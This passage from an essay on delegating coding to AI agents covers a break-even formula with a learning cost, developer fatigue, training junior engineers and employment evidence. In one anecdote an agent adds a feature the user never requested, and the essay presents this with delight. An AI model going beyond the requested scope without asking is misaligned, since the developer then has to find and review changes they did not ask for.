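But a developer can follow Litt's argument without reading every line of code. A tech lead with eight engineers doesn't know all of the code either, but can take part in decisions about it by knowing how the main pieces fit together. Some projects require even less understanding. Around the time of the talk, Willison had Claude Fable 5 write a specification for a simple coding agent, then told it to build the agent from that document. The agent worked well for a first attempt and included a feature he hadn't requested but was delighted to find. He released it under the label "slop-alpha". A developer can get a first version this way with little understanding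 of how it works, but will need to understand more to decide what later versions should do.

Delegating to agents can also be tiring. In Fred Hutch's *The human experience of coding with an agent*, a scientist at the Seattle cancer research centre describes planning a large feature with an agent as mentally taxing, and welcomes the pauses while it runs. Trying to run many agents at once left the scientist "frazzled with a lot of bad code". Other people report managing several agents happily, so this may depend on temperament as much as on technique. Still, a tired developer reviews badly, and the break-even rule does not account for review being worse in the fifth hour than in the first.

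### Who trains the next engineers?

Junior engineers have traditionally learned on tasks that seniors found dull, such as small bug fixes and routine tests. Those are also among the tasks that developers most readily give to agents. The Fred Hutch scientist raises the same concern about research, where students and postdocs learn as apprentices to a senior scientist. If AI takes over that hands-on work, supervisors and funders will have to make a deliberate effort to train people. Some Microsoft developers surveyed by Murphy-Hill and colleagues also wondered how junior colleagues would learn to tell when an agent's output was poor.

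Shen and Tamkin's experiment shows that an engineer can finish a task and understand less of it, so output is a bad measure of learning. Microsoft's junior engineers merged more pull requests when they used agents, but that isn't good evidence that they were learning.

Employment figures are also inconclusive. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the number of engineers after firms adopted agents, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. Even if the total stayed the same, firms could be hiring fewer beginners or giving them no difficult work.

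Agents could also improve training. A junior engineer can ask an agent to explain an unfamiliar function repeatedly without tiring a colleague, and can see a design working the same afternoon instead of a week later. Juniors can also practice writing briefs and judging results years earlier than they would have as managers. How much they learn probably depends on whether they have to explain and defend what the agent produced.

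The break-even rule can include learning if the developer adds a fourth cost, *L*, for the time that doing the task by hand would have saved on later work:

*S* + *R* + *W* + *L* < *T*

Suppose a junior engineer would need four hours to build the login limit by hand and an hour and a half to delegate it. Delegating saves two and a half hours this week, but she should build it herself if that would teach her enough about databases and security to save more time than that over the next year. A senior engineer who has built three such limits would learn almost nothing from building another, so the agent should do it.

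Nobody can measure *L* in advance, and the team that accepts the slower work may not benefit, because the junior may leave for another company first. A team with a deadline will therefore tend to treat *L* as zero. To avoid that, a lead could choose a few tasks each month for juniors to do by hand, using the agent only to answer questions, and leave the rest to the agent.
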